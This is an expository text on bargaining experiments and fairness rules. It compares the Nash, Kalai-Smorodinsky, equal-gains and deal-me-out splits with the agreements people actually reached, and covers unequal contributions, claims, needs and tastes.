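Duffy and colleagues compared the agreements only with the equal-gains and Nash splits. The KS column is calculated from each party's maximum possible gain, which with 60 tokens is about 103 points for the buyer and 55 for the seller. The KS split is slightly further than the Nash split from what people agreed to, so the results count against both.

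The averages stay within about two points of equal gains even where equality greatly reduces the combined total. With 30 tokens, the parties together earned 53 points, whereas the Nash trade would have given them 74. Their trade was still on the Pareto frontier, since a larger one would have left the seller worse off.

They didn't start with equal splits either. When buyers made the first offer, they asked for almost nine percentage points more of the surplus than they got in the final deal. In the first round, opening offers from both sides also favoured buyers with little money, as the Nash split does. The deals became equal as bargainers exchanged offers and gained experience, and Duffy and colleagues point out that this need not reflect a desire for fairness.

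### Outside options, and people who accept less

In game 11, where only the outside options differ, the most common deal was 100/50, which 25 of 76 pairs chose. It fits none of the rules exactly, and it leaves A 10 hens and B 20 above their outside options. Some pairs may have rounded 105/45. Others may have carried the split over from game 9, two rounds earlier, where the outside options were the same and 100/50 gave equal earnings. If a deal within five hens of a rule's split counts as a match, 48 pairs match the 105/45 split of equal gains, Nash and KS, and 11 match deal-me-out.

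This makes it hard to assign people a single rule. Most pairs in game 2 equalised earnings, and only 5 of 92 equalised gains. In game 11, most pairs came close to equalising gains. People seem to favour equal money until it costs somebody too much, and then to look for a deal that gives both parties something for agreeing.

Some people gave up money to earn equal amounts. In five of the twelve games, equal earnings leave the party with the better outside option worse off than if it had taken that option. Navarro and Veszteg relate the number of equal-earnings agreements to how much this party would give up. The last column of the table counts all agreements that left one party below its outside option, whether or not the earnings were equal.

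| Game | Favoured party's outside option, and its earnings at equality | Sacrifice | Equal-money deals | Deals below an outside option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120, 100 | 17% | 36 of 81 | 43 of 81 |
| 4 | 180, 100 | 44% | 20 of 82 | 43 of 82 |
| 7 | 180, 100 | 44% | 12 of 83 | 31 of 83 |
| 8 | 180, 68 | 62% | 0 of 82 | 15 of 82 |
| 11 | 90, 75 | 17% | 14 of 76 | 16 of 76 |

In games 3 and 4, more than half of the agreements left someone with less than their outside option. Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky all treat it as obvious that nobody accepts such an agreement. Confusion can't explain much of this, because in the seven games where an equal split gives everyone at least their outside option, only 10 of 651 agreements left anyone with less.

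Navarro and Veszteg conclude that people accept a sacrifice for equality as long as the sacrifice is moderate. By their count, equal deals make up 32% of agreements where the sacrifice is 17%, 19% where it is 44%, and none where it is 62%. They add that the design is too coarse to find the exact cut-off.

The individual games fit this account less well than the pooled figures do. The sacrifice is 17% in both game 3 and game 11, but 44% of agreements were equal in game 3 and only 18% in game 11. That is a smaller share than in game 4, where the sacrifice is 44%. Game 8 had no equal deals partly because equal earnings there require an awkward split of 116/34. Three pairs in Paris agreed on 115/35.

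Experience could explain part of the decline. Everyone played the games in the same order, and fewer people tended to accept less than their outside option in the later games. Games 4 and 7 are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in a tax that applies when the favoured party gets more than 105 hens. From game 4 to game 7, equal deals fell from 24% to 14%, and deals below an outside option fell from 52% to 37%. A new experiment would need to vary the order to show how much of the decline comes from what bargainers must give up for an equal split.

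It is also unclear how willingly the favoured party made the sacrifice. In slightly more than half of the deals below an outside option, the weaker party had opened by proposing equal earnings and refused to take less. Such a refusal can express a view about fairness or be a bargaining move. Either way, the favoured party could have earned more by clicking the button to quit.

The same refusals also led to breakdowns. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker party turned down anything less than equality, even when the partner's first offer would have left both better off than no deal.

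### How well deal-me-out does

Deal-me-out combines the two tendencies. The early evidence for it came from experiments by Binmore and colleagues in which players took turns making offers. Duffy and colleagues, reviewing those experiments, say the results seem to favour deal-me-out over an equal division of the surplus. Navarro and Veszteg find that when people bargain freely over hens, deal-me-out comes closest to the agreements on average, though plain equality matches slightly more of them exactly.

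Most of deal-me-out's exact matches come from games in which it coincides with equality, so they don't support deal-me-out in particular. In the five games where the two differ, deal-me-out matches 56 of 404 agreements and equal money matches 82. The low number is understandable when people can choose freely, because deal-me-out gives the favoured party exactly what it would get by quitting, and so no reason to agree. In game 11, only three pairs settled on 90/60. Deal-me-out's good average therefore comes largely from lying between the agreements of people who insist on equality and those of people who bargain for more than their outside option.

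Experimenters can also test the rule by measuring how far the split moves when an outside option changes. With a fixed pie and nothing else unequal, adding one point to A's outside option should raise A's payoff by half a point under Nash, KS and equal gains, and leave it unchanged under the equal split. Under deal-me-out, A's payoff should stay the same until the option exceeds half the pie, then rise by a full point for each point added.

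Nejat Anbarci and Nick Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, estimated an effect of about 0.35, according to Navarro and Veszteg. Navarro and Veszteg stress that this is well below 1, but the more useful benchmark is one half, the effect that equal gains predicts, and 0.35 is not so far from it. The average can also hide differences between pairs. If 70% of pairs followed equal gains and 30% split the pie equally whatever the options, the average effect would be 0.35 even though no pair had moved by that amount. Duffy and colleagues note that participants in such experiments often split the pie equally regardless of disagreement payoffs.

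In the hen games, the effect is only about 0.1 when an equal split would give everyone at least their outside option, and about 0.3 when it would give someone less. Deal-me-out predicts this kind of increase, but a much larger one.

### When equality costs money

In the 1974 game with the cap, the parties lost nothing by splitting equally, because they shared a dollar however they divided it. For this reason, Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, consider it a weak test of Nash's axiom. They had 112 people in Norwich choose from two or three fixed contracts, with two minutes to chat and agree. If the two parties didn't agree, both got nothing.

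In one series of games, Galeotti and colleagues had pairs bargain over three contracts. One paid 40 points to the first party and 120 to the second, another paid the reverse, and the third paid both the same amount, which was lowered from game to game. When the equal contract paid 80 points each, 95% of pairs chose it. This share fell to 83% at 70 points, 79% at 60, 46% at 50 and 4% at 40, where one party could earn 120 without the other earning less.

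If points measure utility, Nash predicts a sudden switch in this series from the equal contract to the unequal one between 70 and 60 points each, because the equal contract's product falls from 4,900 to 3,600, while the unequal contract's is 40 × 120 = 4,800. KS predicts the equal contract down to 50 points. Neither predicts the gradual decline, which suggests that people differ in how much they will give up for equality. KS predicts more of the agreements than Nash does.

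That is the reverse of the result with the 60-cent cap, because in both experiments the rule that prescribed equal money did better, and that rule was Nash in the game with the cap and KS here. A designer who wants to compare Nash with KS therefore needs a game in which neither equalises earnings and both give equally round numbers.

Galeotti and colleagues also found a violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives. When they removed one of the two unequal contracts, the equal contract became less popular. When the equal contract gave each player 50 points, for example, its share fell from 46% to 32%. With only one unequal contract left, the equal one no longer looks like a compromise between two extremes. The average effect was modest, with the equal contract's share falling from 40% with three contracts to 35% with two across all eleven such comparisons.

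Many pairs chose between two unequal contracts by playing rock-paper-scissors over the chat, and the losers almost always honored the result. A fair draw between 40/120 and 120/40 gives each party 80 points on average, which is better than 50 for certain, and treats both alike. When there was only one unequal contract, hardly anyone proposed a draw. Parties who can talk may therefore create lotteries even from a short list of contracts, so the designer should calculate what each rule prescribes when lotteries are included.

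### Recent variations

Chat may push people towards equality. *An experimental Nash program* (2025), a study of bargaining over coalitions, found more equal divisions with free-form chat than without it. But chat can't fully explain the results above, because the buyers and sellers in the experiment by Duffy and colleagues equalised their gains without it.

More parties make equality harder to sustain. *How robust is the equal split?* (2025) reports that groups of three who could not transfer payoffs stayed close to equality only if the deal was also efficient and no subgroup could do better by itself. Participants prioritized equality when efficient deals were hard to find, and efficiency when they were easy to find. A game that combines several differences may therefore produce equal splits because people find the numbers too much trouble to work out.

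In all of these experiments, researchers infer a rule from the deals that people reach. Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, instead ask participants to choose between equal division, equal gains and proportional division before they bargain. An experimenter can then see when people depart from the rule they chose, which is impossible from the final splits alone.

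## Unequal contributions to the pie

The people who bargained over hens, poker chips and dollar bills had not helped produce them, so nobody could claim a larger share for having done more of the work. Business partners dividing a year's profit can usually make that claim. It is easy to design a division game in which players produce the surplus before they divide it, and this is useful for studying fairness because the standard theory of bargaining predicts that it will make no difference to the split.

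### A record that changes no payoffs

Suppose A made 80 units in an earlier task and B made 20. Each unit is worth one point, and all 100 points are in a joint account that neither can draw on until both agree to a split. Both outside options are zero and there is no cap. A and B can reach the same payoffs as if the 100 points were a windfall, so every rule except the proportional split gives 50/50.

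The hours spent on the task don't change this. In standard theory, whatever the parties spent on producing the pie is sunk by the time they bargain and should not affect the outcome. Colzani and Santos-Pinto (2021) quote the economist Emin Karagözoğlu on this point in *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?*

The joint account is essential because if the parties could take home what they had made, their outside options would be 80 and 20. There would be no surplus, and 80/20 would be the only split both could accept, whatever they thought was fair. The game should also end after one division, because B might otherwise give A more just to keep A working.

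With these precautions, unequal bargaining strength can't explain a departure from 50/50, but a need to coordinate still could. Two people who can agree on almost any split need some reason to settle on one, and even bargainers who don't care about fairness can use the record of how much each produced. A spectator who divides the pie for others doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

### What counts as a contribution

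"In proportion to contribution" can mean more than one rule. Suppose A worked for two hours with a machine won in a draw, while B worked for three hours without one. The machine doubles a person's output, so A made 80 units instead of 40.

| Measure of contribution | A | B | Split of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units made | 80 | 20 | 80/20 |
| Units each would have made without the machine | 40 | 20 | 66.7/33.3 |
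| Hours worked | 2 | 3 | 40/60 |
| Units lost if the party had not worked | 80 | 20 | 80/20 |
| None (equal split) | – | – | 50/50 |

A can defend 80/20 by saying that people own what they make, and that B had the same chance of winning the machine. B can reply that winning a draw isn't work. Removing the machine's effect meets that objection but still gives A two thirds, because A would have made 20 units an hour without it and B made fewer than seven. If A's speed is a natural gift, B could call that luck too and ask for a split by hours. But hours are a crude measure of effort, and splitting by them rewards working slowly.

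The designer has to specify what the machine does. If it quadrupled A's output, A would have made 20 units without it, the same as B. Correcting for the machine would then give 50/50, and a judge who made this correction would choose the same split as one who ignored the work altogether. Even in the version in the table, the equal split and the split by hours are only ten points apart. Cutting A's time to one hour changes the split based on hours to 25/75 and raises the smallest separation between the four different answers to 13.3 points.

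The loss from removing a party equals that party's output only when people work separately. Suppose instead that A could make 60 units alone, B could make 20 alone, and together they make 100. Removing A would cut output by 80 units, and removing B would cut it by 40. These losses add up to 120, which is more than the pie. Scaling them down in proportion gives A 66.7 units and B 33.3.

The Shapley value, a solution from cooperative game theory, treats the overlap differently. As Lu and Stancsics (2024) explain in *Characterizing Multiplayer Free-Form Bargaining*, it gives each player the average of what that player adds across all the orders in which the players could join. A adds 60 when joining first and 80 when joining second, so A gets 70. B adds 20 or 40, so B gets 30. If neither could make anything alone, the Shapley value would split the pie 50/50, however unequal the hours they worked.

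With two players, the Shapley value is calculated the same way as the equal-gains split, using what each player could make alone as the outside option, but the justification is different. If both players get nothing without a deal, equal gains gives 50/50, while the Shapley value of the earlier production is still 70/30.

### Paying for work but not for luck

Konow (1996), in *A Positive Theory of Economic Fairness*, used telephone interviews and questionnaires to support his accountability principle. Under this principle, a person's fair share varies in proportion to the relevant things they can influence, such as effort, but not with things they can't reasonably influence, such as a physical handicap.

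Konow (2000) then tested the principle in *Fair Shares* with real money and 360 participants at a university in Los Angeles. Pairs of students, sitting in separate rooms, stuffed letters into envelopes and earned money for a joint account. If A and B prepared xA and xB letters, the principle gives A the fraction xA / (xA + xB) of the account, regardless of how much each letter earned.

In one version every letter earned 50 cents, and nobody could finish the stack in the five minutes allowed. The more productive partner finished 52% more letters on average. In the other version everyone finished ten letters, but Konow arbitrarily credited one partner with 55 to 75 cents per letter and the other with 25 to 45. The favoured partner brought in 87% more money for the same work, so a split in proportion to money earned would have been roughly 65/35. The workers didn't know how the money would be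 divided until they had finished, so expectations about the split couldn't affect how hard they worked.

For some pairs, a spectator who received a fixed fee divided the money. When only the credit per letter differed, 87.5% of spectators split the money exactly equally. When the number of letters differed, their divisions were on average close to proportional to the letters, but only 45.8% were exactly proportional. Konow suspected that spectators disliked just copying the amounts that the form listed for each worker. In extra sessions, the form listed each worker's letters but only the pair's total money, and exactly proportional divisions rose to 79.2%. Printing each party's earnings next to the question may therefore produce more scattered answers than leaving the calculation to the spectator.

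The two versions distinguish division by output, division by effort and equal division only when used together. Dividing by output and dividing by effort give the same split when all letters earn the same, and dividing by effort gives an equal split when everyone does the same work. Even together, the versions don't show whether people would compensate for differences in talent, because dexterity and hard work both produce more letters.

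Participants who divided the money between themselves and a partner took more than the principle allows. They kept 64% on average when their letters entitled them to 52%, and 59% when they were entitled to half under the principle. Some seem to have changed their view of fairness to suit themselves, a separate problem from the choice of measure.

How luck enters production may also matter. Becker (2011), in *Accountability and the fairness bias in the context of joint production*, compared luck as a factor of production with luck as a bonus. Participants largely ignored the bonuses and still divided mostly by effort. A's machine is a factor of production, so people who would ignore a bonus of 40 units might not ignore 40 extra units that A made with the machine.

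### Estimating how many people follow each rule

Konow asked how well one principle explains people's choices. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) assumed that people hold different principles and estimated how common each one is. They gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, about $50 at the time. A random draw decided whether a student's investments would double or quadruple. Each student then chose to invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two games and kept whatever was left. In each game, both members of a pair proposed a division of their joint income, and a random draw decided which proposal counted.

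Suppose one player invests 200 kroner at the high rate and produces 800, while the other invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. Strict egalitarians consider 500/500 fair. Libertarians, in the paper's terminology, give each player what they produced, 800/200. Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their investment but not for their rate of return, so they divide the total 2:1, or about 667/333. In the example of A and B, dividing equally, by output, and by output without the machine gives the same three percentage splits.

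Other combinations of rates and investments make some of these groups choose the same split. Libertarians and liberal egalitarians agree when rates are equal and investments are unequal. With equal investments and unequal rates, only libertarians want an unequal split. If a player with the high rate invests 100 and a player with the low rate invests 200, both produce 400, so strict egalitarians and libertarians both choose an equal split.

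Average offers cannot distinguish between these rules. If two players share a rule, their fair offers to each other add up to the whole pie, so the average is always half. The experimenter has to look at how each person's offer changes with the investments and rates.

A further difficulty is that people keep more than they consider fair. In the model used by Cappelen and colleagues, a person who keeps y out of a total X, and considers m fair, has utility

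γy − β(y − m)² / (2X),

where γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. Setting the derivative to zero gives y = m + (γ/β)X, as long as that is less than the whole pie. A person with the median weight on fairness, who considers an equal split of 1,000 kroner fair, most prefers to keep 650 and offer 350. In the example with 800 and 200 kroner, the player who produced 800 might offer 350 as a somewhat selfish strict egalitarian, or about 333 as a liberal egalitarian who follows the rule exactly. One offer can't separate the two, but offers from different situations can help.

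Cappelen and colleagues estimate that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians. The standard errors are between 7 and 9 percentage points, so the order of the two largest groups is uncertain. The estimates apply only to the group as a whole. Sorting individual students into these types would have revealed little, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three rules required.

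The estimated shares depend heavily on which rules the model includes. Without liberal egalitarianism, the model fits much worse but still yields estimates of 67.4% strict egalitarians and 32.6% libertarians. A researcher who hadn't thought to include a rule that corrects for luck would have concluded that two thirds of the students wanted strict equality.

With this measure of responsibility, the experiment may also understate how many people would reward someone for a real difference in effort or sacrifice. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, so a partner who had put only 100 into one game had usually put 200 into the other. Liberal egalitarians were therefore mostly rewarding a choice of which game got the larger amount.

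### Claims that exceed the pie

Past contributions can also give people claims that now add up to more than the pie. In *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2003) had 45 pairs of students in Vienna play the heads of two departments. The winner of a general knowledge quiz earned a claim to 1,660 points out of a salary budget of 2,490, and the loser a claim to 830. The budget then had an 11 in 12 chance of shrinking to 2,050 points, which the two had 15 minutes to divide. Without a deal both got nothing, so their bargaining positions were equal.

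Just before bargaining, the participants privately stated what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. The winner's share averaged 62.8% in their answers and 60.5% in the agreements. Only 11% of agreements were equal splits, and the most common agreement was the 2:1 split in proportion to the claims. Even losers thought the winner should get 61.6%. Losers appealed to fairness or entitlement in 28 messages, and in 13 of these they supported paying the better performer more, against their own interest.

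Gächter and Riedl (2006), in *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, used the same pie with two other pairs of claims, and had separate groups judge fairness and bargain. Fifty-nine students read a description of the case and named the division that a neutral arbitrator would consider fair. Forty pairs of other participants earned their claims in a quiz and then bargained. The table gives the winner's share in both studies, next to the shares under three traditional rules for dividing an amount smaller than the total claims.

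| Claims of winner / loser | Judged fair | Agreed | In proportion to claims | Equal, but no more than the claim | Equal losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,660 / 830 (2003) | 62.8% | 60.5% | 66.7% | 59.5% | 70.2% |
| 1,640 / 850 (2006) | 65.2% | 57.3% | 65.9% | 58.5% | 69.3% |
| 1,980 / 510 (2006) | 75.4% | 58.5% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 85.9% |

In the 2006 study, the more unequal claims raised the judged share by ten percentage points but the agreed share by only one. A loser can veto a deal just as easily with a claim of 510 as with a claim of 850, which may explain why the agreed share hardly changed. The claims did have some effect, because every agreement in a control group without claims was an equal split. The sample is small, with nine agreements for the 1,640/850 claims and 22 for the 1,980/510 claims.

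Averages can be misleading about which rule people used. With claims of 1,660 and 830, the average agreement is close to the split that gives the loser the full 830, but that split wasn't the most common one, and a mixture of equal and 2:1 splits would also give the winner about 60% on average. With claims of 1,980 and 510, the average judgement almost exactly matches the split that gives the loser the full 510, but only seven of the 29 judgements were closest to that split, while 14 were closest to the proportional one.

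The loser could take more than the claim if the winner agreed, so these claims aren't caps. They aren't quite contributions either, because the quiz didn't produce the budget and the claims depended only on who scored higher, not by how much. In a control group for the 2003 study, winners answered on average only 2.7 more of the 16 questions correctly than losers. If a winner gets ten right and a loser seven, a split by correct answers is 59/41, well short of 2:1. The instructions also said that the firm had always paid the better performer more. Someone who chose 2:1 may have been following that practice, so a test of contribution alone should leave out this precedent.

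### Contributions that the parties can dispute

The parties may accept the same rule and still disagree about the facts. In a quiz experiment in Lausanne, Colzani and Santos-Pinto made the size of the pie depend on how well a pair had done together. Pairs whose average rank was in the better half had 39 Swiss francs to divide, and the others had 20. The bargainers learned the size of the pie and which of them had done better, but not how much each had contributed. They had ten minutes to agree, and both got nothing if they failed.

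Half of the 190 participants took an easy quiz and half a hard one. People tend to overestimate their rank after an easy test and underestimate it after a hard one, because they forget that everyone else faced the same questions. After the easy quiz, 15% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 4% after the hard quiz. All the failures after the easy quiz were in pairs with the small pie, 28% of which failed to agree. When the pie was large, every pair agreed, mostly on an equal split.

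The percentages reflect only about seven failures against two, so the exact rates don't deserve much weight. The difference does fit the participants' views of a fair share, which conflicted more after the easy quiz. Two people who both think they did well can presumably each blame the other for a small pie. An observer who saw only the failures might conclude that the parties followed different fairness rules, when both wanted to be paid by performance but disagreed about who had done well.

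Hiding the record altogether removes the effect under study. Colzani and Santos-Pinto cite an earlier experiment by Karagözoğlu and Riedl in which pairs tended to split equally if they didn't know who had done better, and favoured the better performer if they did. A designer who wants to test the rule should show both parties the exact units, the hours and the effect of the machine. Even then, they may interpret the numbers differently. In Gächter and Riedl's 2003 study, losers were more likely than winners to attribute the quiz result to chance.

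### Contributions that also confer power

How people get their roles can matter as much as the roles themselves. Gächter and Riedl describe a 1985 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer in which one participant had the sole right to divide the money. Participants who had earned this right behaved more selfishly than those who got it at random. This shows that people feel entitled to use power they have earned, but not how they would reward a contribution when both parties have equal power. For A and B, a cleaner comparison would keep the output, hours and joint account the same, and assign the machine by a draw in one version and by a quiz in the other. Any difference in the split would show how far people treat an earned advantage differently from a lucky one.

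Power is harder to remove when the parties bargain before they produce anything. In the experiment by Lu and Stancsics, three players had five minutes to chat about whom to include in a group and how to share what it would earn. No group could earn anything without one of them, called the big player. Adding a second small player usually increased the total. Participants who did better in an earlier task with on-screen sliders were more likely to become the big player, so the role was partly earned.

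Suppose all three players together earn 100, and the big player and either small player can earn 90 without the third. The group would lose 100 without the big player but only 10 without one of the small players. The Shapley value gives the big player 63.3 and each small player 18.3. If the big player ends up with 63, the others may have been rewarding a larger contribution or giving in to a threat to leave one of them out. Lu and Stancsics found that the big player's share rose with bargaining power, but only when the threat to exclude a small player was credible. The big player received high payoffs only when a small player was left out. This suggests that power, more than respect for contributions, raised the big player's share, although many groups split the money equally.

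In one treatment, one of the three players added nothing to any group, so the other two could have left this player out without reducing the total. The Shapley value gives such a player zero, but these players received about a fifth of the total on average, which neither contribution nor bargaining power can explain. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone considered a fifth fair, because the average would be the same if 60% of groups split equally and the rest gave the player nothing. Roles changed at random every round, so some participants may have been generous because they could be in the same position next time.

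Finishing production before bargaining starts solves most of this problem for A and B. A can no longer threaten to withhold the 80 units, because they are already in the joint account, and B's consent is worth exactly as much as A's.

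## Unequal needs and tastes

A contribution is something a party did before the division, while needs and tastes concern what a party can do with its share afterwards. Bargaining theory records both needs and tastes as utility numbers. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, asked whether people judge needs and tastes alike. They worked out in advance what each rule prescribes and changed very little between versions of a question, so their questions are still a good model for separating rules.

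### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Jones and Smith have to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for vitamin F. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's body gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. More vitamin is always better, and they can't trade afterwards.

Jones has no use for avocados, so every efficient division gives them all to Smith, and only the grapefruit are in dispute. If Jones gets g grapefruit, the amounts of vitamin in milligrams are

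Jones: 100g

Smith: 50(12 − g) + 50 × 12 = 1,200 − 50g.

Suppose both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash product is then 100g(1,200 − 50g), or 5,000 × g(24 − g). It rises until g = 12, so the Nash split gives Jones all the grapefruit. Each party could get at most 1,200 milligrams, so the KS split gives them equal amounts. Solving 100g = 1,200 − 50g gives Jones 8 grapefruit and each party 800 milligrams. After rescaling, this is the earlier game in which Nash and KS differ most, with Jones as the party whose cap is 50.

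Yaari and Bar-Hillel also calculated the solutions for a different disagreement point, at which each party keeps six of each fruit. Jones and Smith then get 600 milligrams each. Both do at least that well as long as Jones gets between 6 and 12 grapefruit, and the frontier is straight over that range. Nash and KS therefore both give Jones 9 grapefruit, the midpoint.

Utilitarianism gives Jones all 12 grapefruit because it maximises total vitamin intake, and Jones gets twice as much vitamin from each grapefruit as Smith does. Maximin, which makes the worse-off party as well off as possible, gives Jones 8, as KS does, because any other number would leave one of them with less than 800 milligrams.

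Lowering Smith's rate from 50 to 20 milligrams per fruit separates KS from maximin. The change only rescales Smith's utility, so Nash still gives Jones 12 grapefruit and KS still gives Jones 8. Maximin now requires 100g = 20(24 − g), where g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets. This cuts Jones to 4 grapefruit and leaves both with 400 milligrams.

Most respondents were applicants to the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. They answered one version of the question at the end of their entrance exam, with five minutes to pick the most just division from a list. With Smith's rate at 50, 82% of 163 respondents gave Jones 8 grapefruit. With the rate at 20, 82% of 146 gave Jones 4, and only 7% gave Jones 8. KS fitted the first set of answers only because it happened to equalise vitamins there. The bargainers who divided poker chips and hens similarly equalised money. In both versions, helping the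 worse-off party and making the parties equal lead to the same division, so the answers don't show which of the two respondents wanted.

Support for equal vitamins fell when equality meant a large loss for Jones and a small gain for Smith. In a third version, Smith's rate was 9.1, so equality left Jones with only 2 grapefruit. That gives Jones 600 milligrams less than the KS division and Smith 55 more. Only 38% of 52 respondents chose equality. Another 27% gave Jones 6 grapefruit, and 17% gave each party six of both fruits, although Jones can't use avocados.

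### The same numbers as tastes

Other applicants read about tastes instead of needs. Jones likes grapefruit and will buy any number at up to $1.00 a pound, but detests avocados. Smith likes both fruits equally and will pay up to $0.50 a pound for either. They are in the same tax bracket, so a dollar should mean roughly the same to both. The formulas are the same, with cents in place of milligrams. In another version, Smith's limit was $0.20, which matches the metabolism of 20 in the needs version.

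| Jones's grapefruit | Needs, 50 mg | Tastes, $0.50 | Needs, 20 mg | Tastes, $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | not listed | not listed | 82% | 6% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| 8 | 82% | 28% | 7% | 28% |
| 9 | 8% | 24% | not listed | not listed |
| 12 | 2% | 35% | 3% | 47% |
| 6, plus half the avocados | 8% | 9% | 4% | 12% |
| Respondents | 163 | 122 | 146 | 102 |

With Smith at $0.50, only 28% chose 8 and 35% gave Jones every grapefruit. The contrast is even sharper in the last two columns, where most people compensated Smith for a poor metabolism but hardly anyone compensated him for a lack of enthusiasm. *Judgments of Distributive Justice* (Bar-Hillel, 1992) describes the same reversal in later surveys, where the person who gets less out of each fruit receives more when the problem is about need and less when it is about pleasure.

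It is less clear that respondents penalised Smith for liking the fruit less. The share who gave Jones all 12 rose from 35% to 47%, but the share who gave Jones at least 8 fell from 87% to 75%. The list of answers had also changed, with 4 replacing 9, so some people who chose 12 might have preferred 9.

None of these rules can explain the difference between needs and tastes. Each rule uses only the two formulas to describe Jones and Smith, so it must give the same answer in both versions. Schokkaert, in *Mr. Fairmind Is Post-Welfarist*, considers this finding more robust than any ranking of the rules. He reads it as evidence against welfarism, the view that only people's levels of welfare matter, whatever their source.

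A welfarist could object that the formulas look alike but measure different things. What Smith will pay for a fruit may not reflect how much Smith enjoys it. If Smith enjoys every fruit as much as Jones enjoys a grapefruit, maximin gives Jones all 12 grapefruit, which is the most popular answer. This defence works only for rules that compare the parties' utilities, such as maximin and utilitarianism. Nash and KS are scale invariant, so rescaling Smith's utility doesn't change the splits they recommend.

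The popular answer of 12 is also hard to interpret because some respondents may simply have been equalizing the number of pieces of fruit. It gives Jones 12 grapefruit and Smith 12 avocados, and each likes the fruit they get.

The cover story is therefore part of the game, along with the pie, the outside options and the payoffs. Replacing medicine with concert tickets to make a familiar game look new can change which split people consider fair, apart from any unintended effects of wording on language models. A designer can also change the story deliberately, using two games with the same numbers and different stories to test whether a judge cares about what the payoffs stand for. Both versions should then give the same help with the arithmetic. In the vitamin questions, the list showed how many milligrams each party would get, which made the equal division easy to spot.

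### Would a label be enough?

An obvious reply is to label the problems, so that maximin could apply to those marked "needs" and some other rule to those marked "tastes". Yaari and Bar-Hillel find this persuasive for invented problems but doubt that it works in general. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials. This requirement could be a need, a taste or a matter of productivity, and most real problems contain a similar mixture.

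In another of their questions, Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and an avocado none, Smith believes that each contains 50, and nobody knows the truth. Of 145 respondents, 51% gave Jones 8 grapefruit and 34% gave Jones and Smith six of each fruit apiece. If both would pay a cent per milligram, their price limits are the same as in the tastes version, so a difference in beliefs can easily become a difference in tastes.

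People can answer two problems about needs differently even when the possible payoffs are the same. In the last version, each grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F and no G, and each avocado contains 100 milligrams of G and no F. Smith needs G. Jones needs F, but can use it only with half as much G. To benefit from g grapefruit, Jones needs g/2 avocados, which leaves Smith with 100(12 − g/2) = 1,200 − 50g milligrams, as in the first question. Yet only 37% of 110 respondents chose 800 milligrams each, while 38% chose 1,200 for Jones and 600 for Smith, a division that 2% had chosen in the first question. One possible reason is that the 1,200/600 division now gives each party six avocados, the only fruit that both can use.

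The reply is stronger for a game designer than for a theorist of justice, because the designer writes the story and can state outright that a difference is a need. But "need" can mean many things, so the game has to specify what the need consists of.

### Three ways to specify a need

*Need, Equity, and Accountability* (Bauer, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a need as the amount of a good that someone requires to avoid harm and that other people recognise as necessary. A game can represent a need as a conversion rate, a threshold or a penalty for falling short. The table gives an example of each, in which A and B divide 100 points, only A has a special need, and both get zero points without a deal.

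| A's need | Equal split of payoffs | Equal gains | Nash | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion rate: A needs two points for the benefit that B gets from one | 66.7/33.3 | 66.7/33.3 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Threshold: with at least 60 points, A earns 40 more elsewhere | 50/50 | 50/50 | 60/40 | 58.3/41.7 |
| Penalty: A loses an extra point for each point short of 60, even without a deal | 53.3/46.7 | 33.3/66.7 | 50/50 | 44.4/55.6 |

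A conversion rate is the simplest way to express a need, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel used one. Its weakness is that no amount is enough for A, so A's need can look like a low value per point with a medical explanation.

A threshold defines when A's need is met, but it makes A's payoff jump at that point. Unless the parties can draw lots, the set of payoffs is no longer convex, and the usual proofs for Nash and KS don't apply. In the example, the KS split leaves A 1.7 points short of the threshold, and few judges would recommend that split.

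A penalty avoids the jump but can perversely lower the needy party's share. If talks fail, A has no points and suffers the full penalty of 60, so even a poor deal is a large gain for A, and the equal-gains rule therefore gives A only a third of the points. If a relief fund covers the penalty when there is no deal, A's no-deal payoff is zero, and A gets 53.3 points under both equality rules, 60 under Nash and 59.2 under KS. The designer should therefore decide what happens to a needy party without a deal before drawing conclusions from a low share.

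Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020), in *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, tested need thresholds with 288 participants in Vienna and Hamburg. Groups of three divided 24 points, and anyone who reached their own threshold could earn more by solving tasks in a second stage. One central player could make a deal with either of the others, and those two also decided what the third player got. The third player reached a threshold of 1 point in 69% of cases, 5 points in 55%, 9 points in 27% and 12 points in 25%. The largest drop was between the thresholds of 5 and 9, which are below and above the equal share of 8. Kittel and colleagues suspect that some players used equality as an excuse for keeping more.

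A stated threshold can also lower someone's share. In *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* (Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger, 2024), players knew either everyone's threshold or only their own. Groups met everyone's needs more often when thresholds were public, but players with low thresholds tended to get less, because those who made the deal gave them exactly what they needed. Equal shares were more common when thresholds were private. A game that states needs openly should therefore include a need below the equal share, to show whether people compensate for need or just use the stated need as a target.

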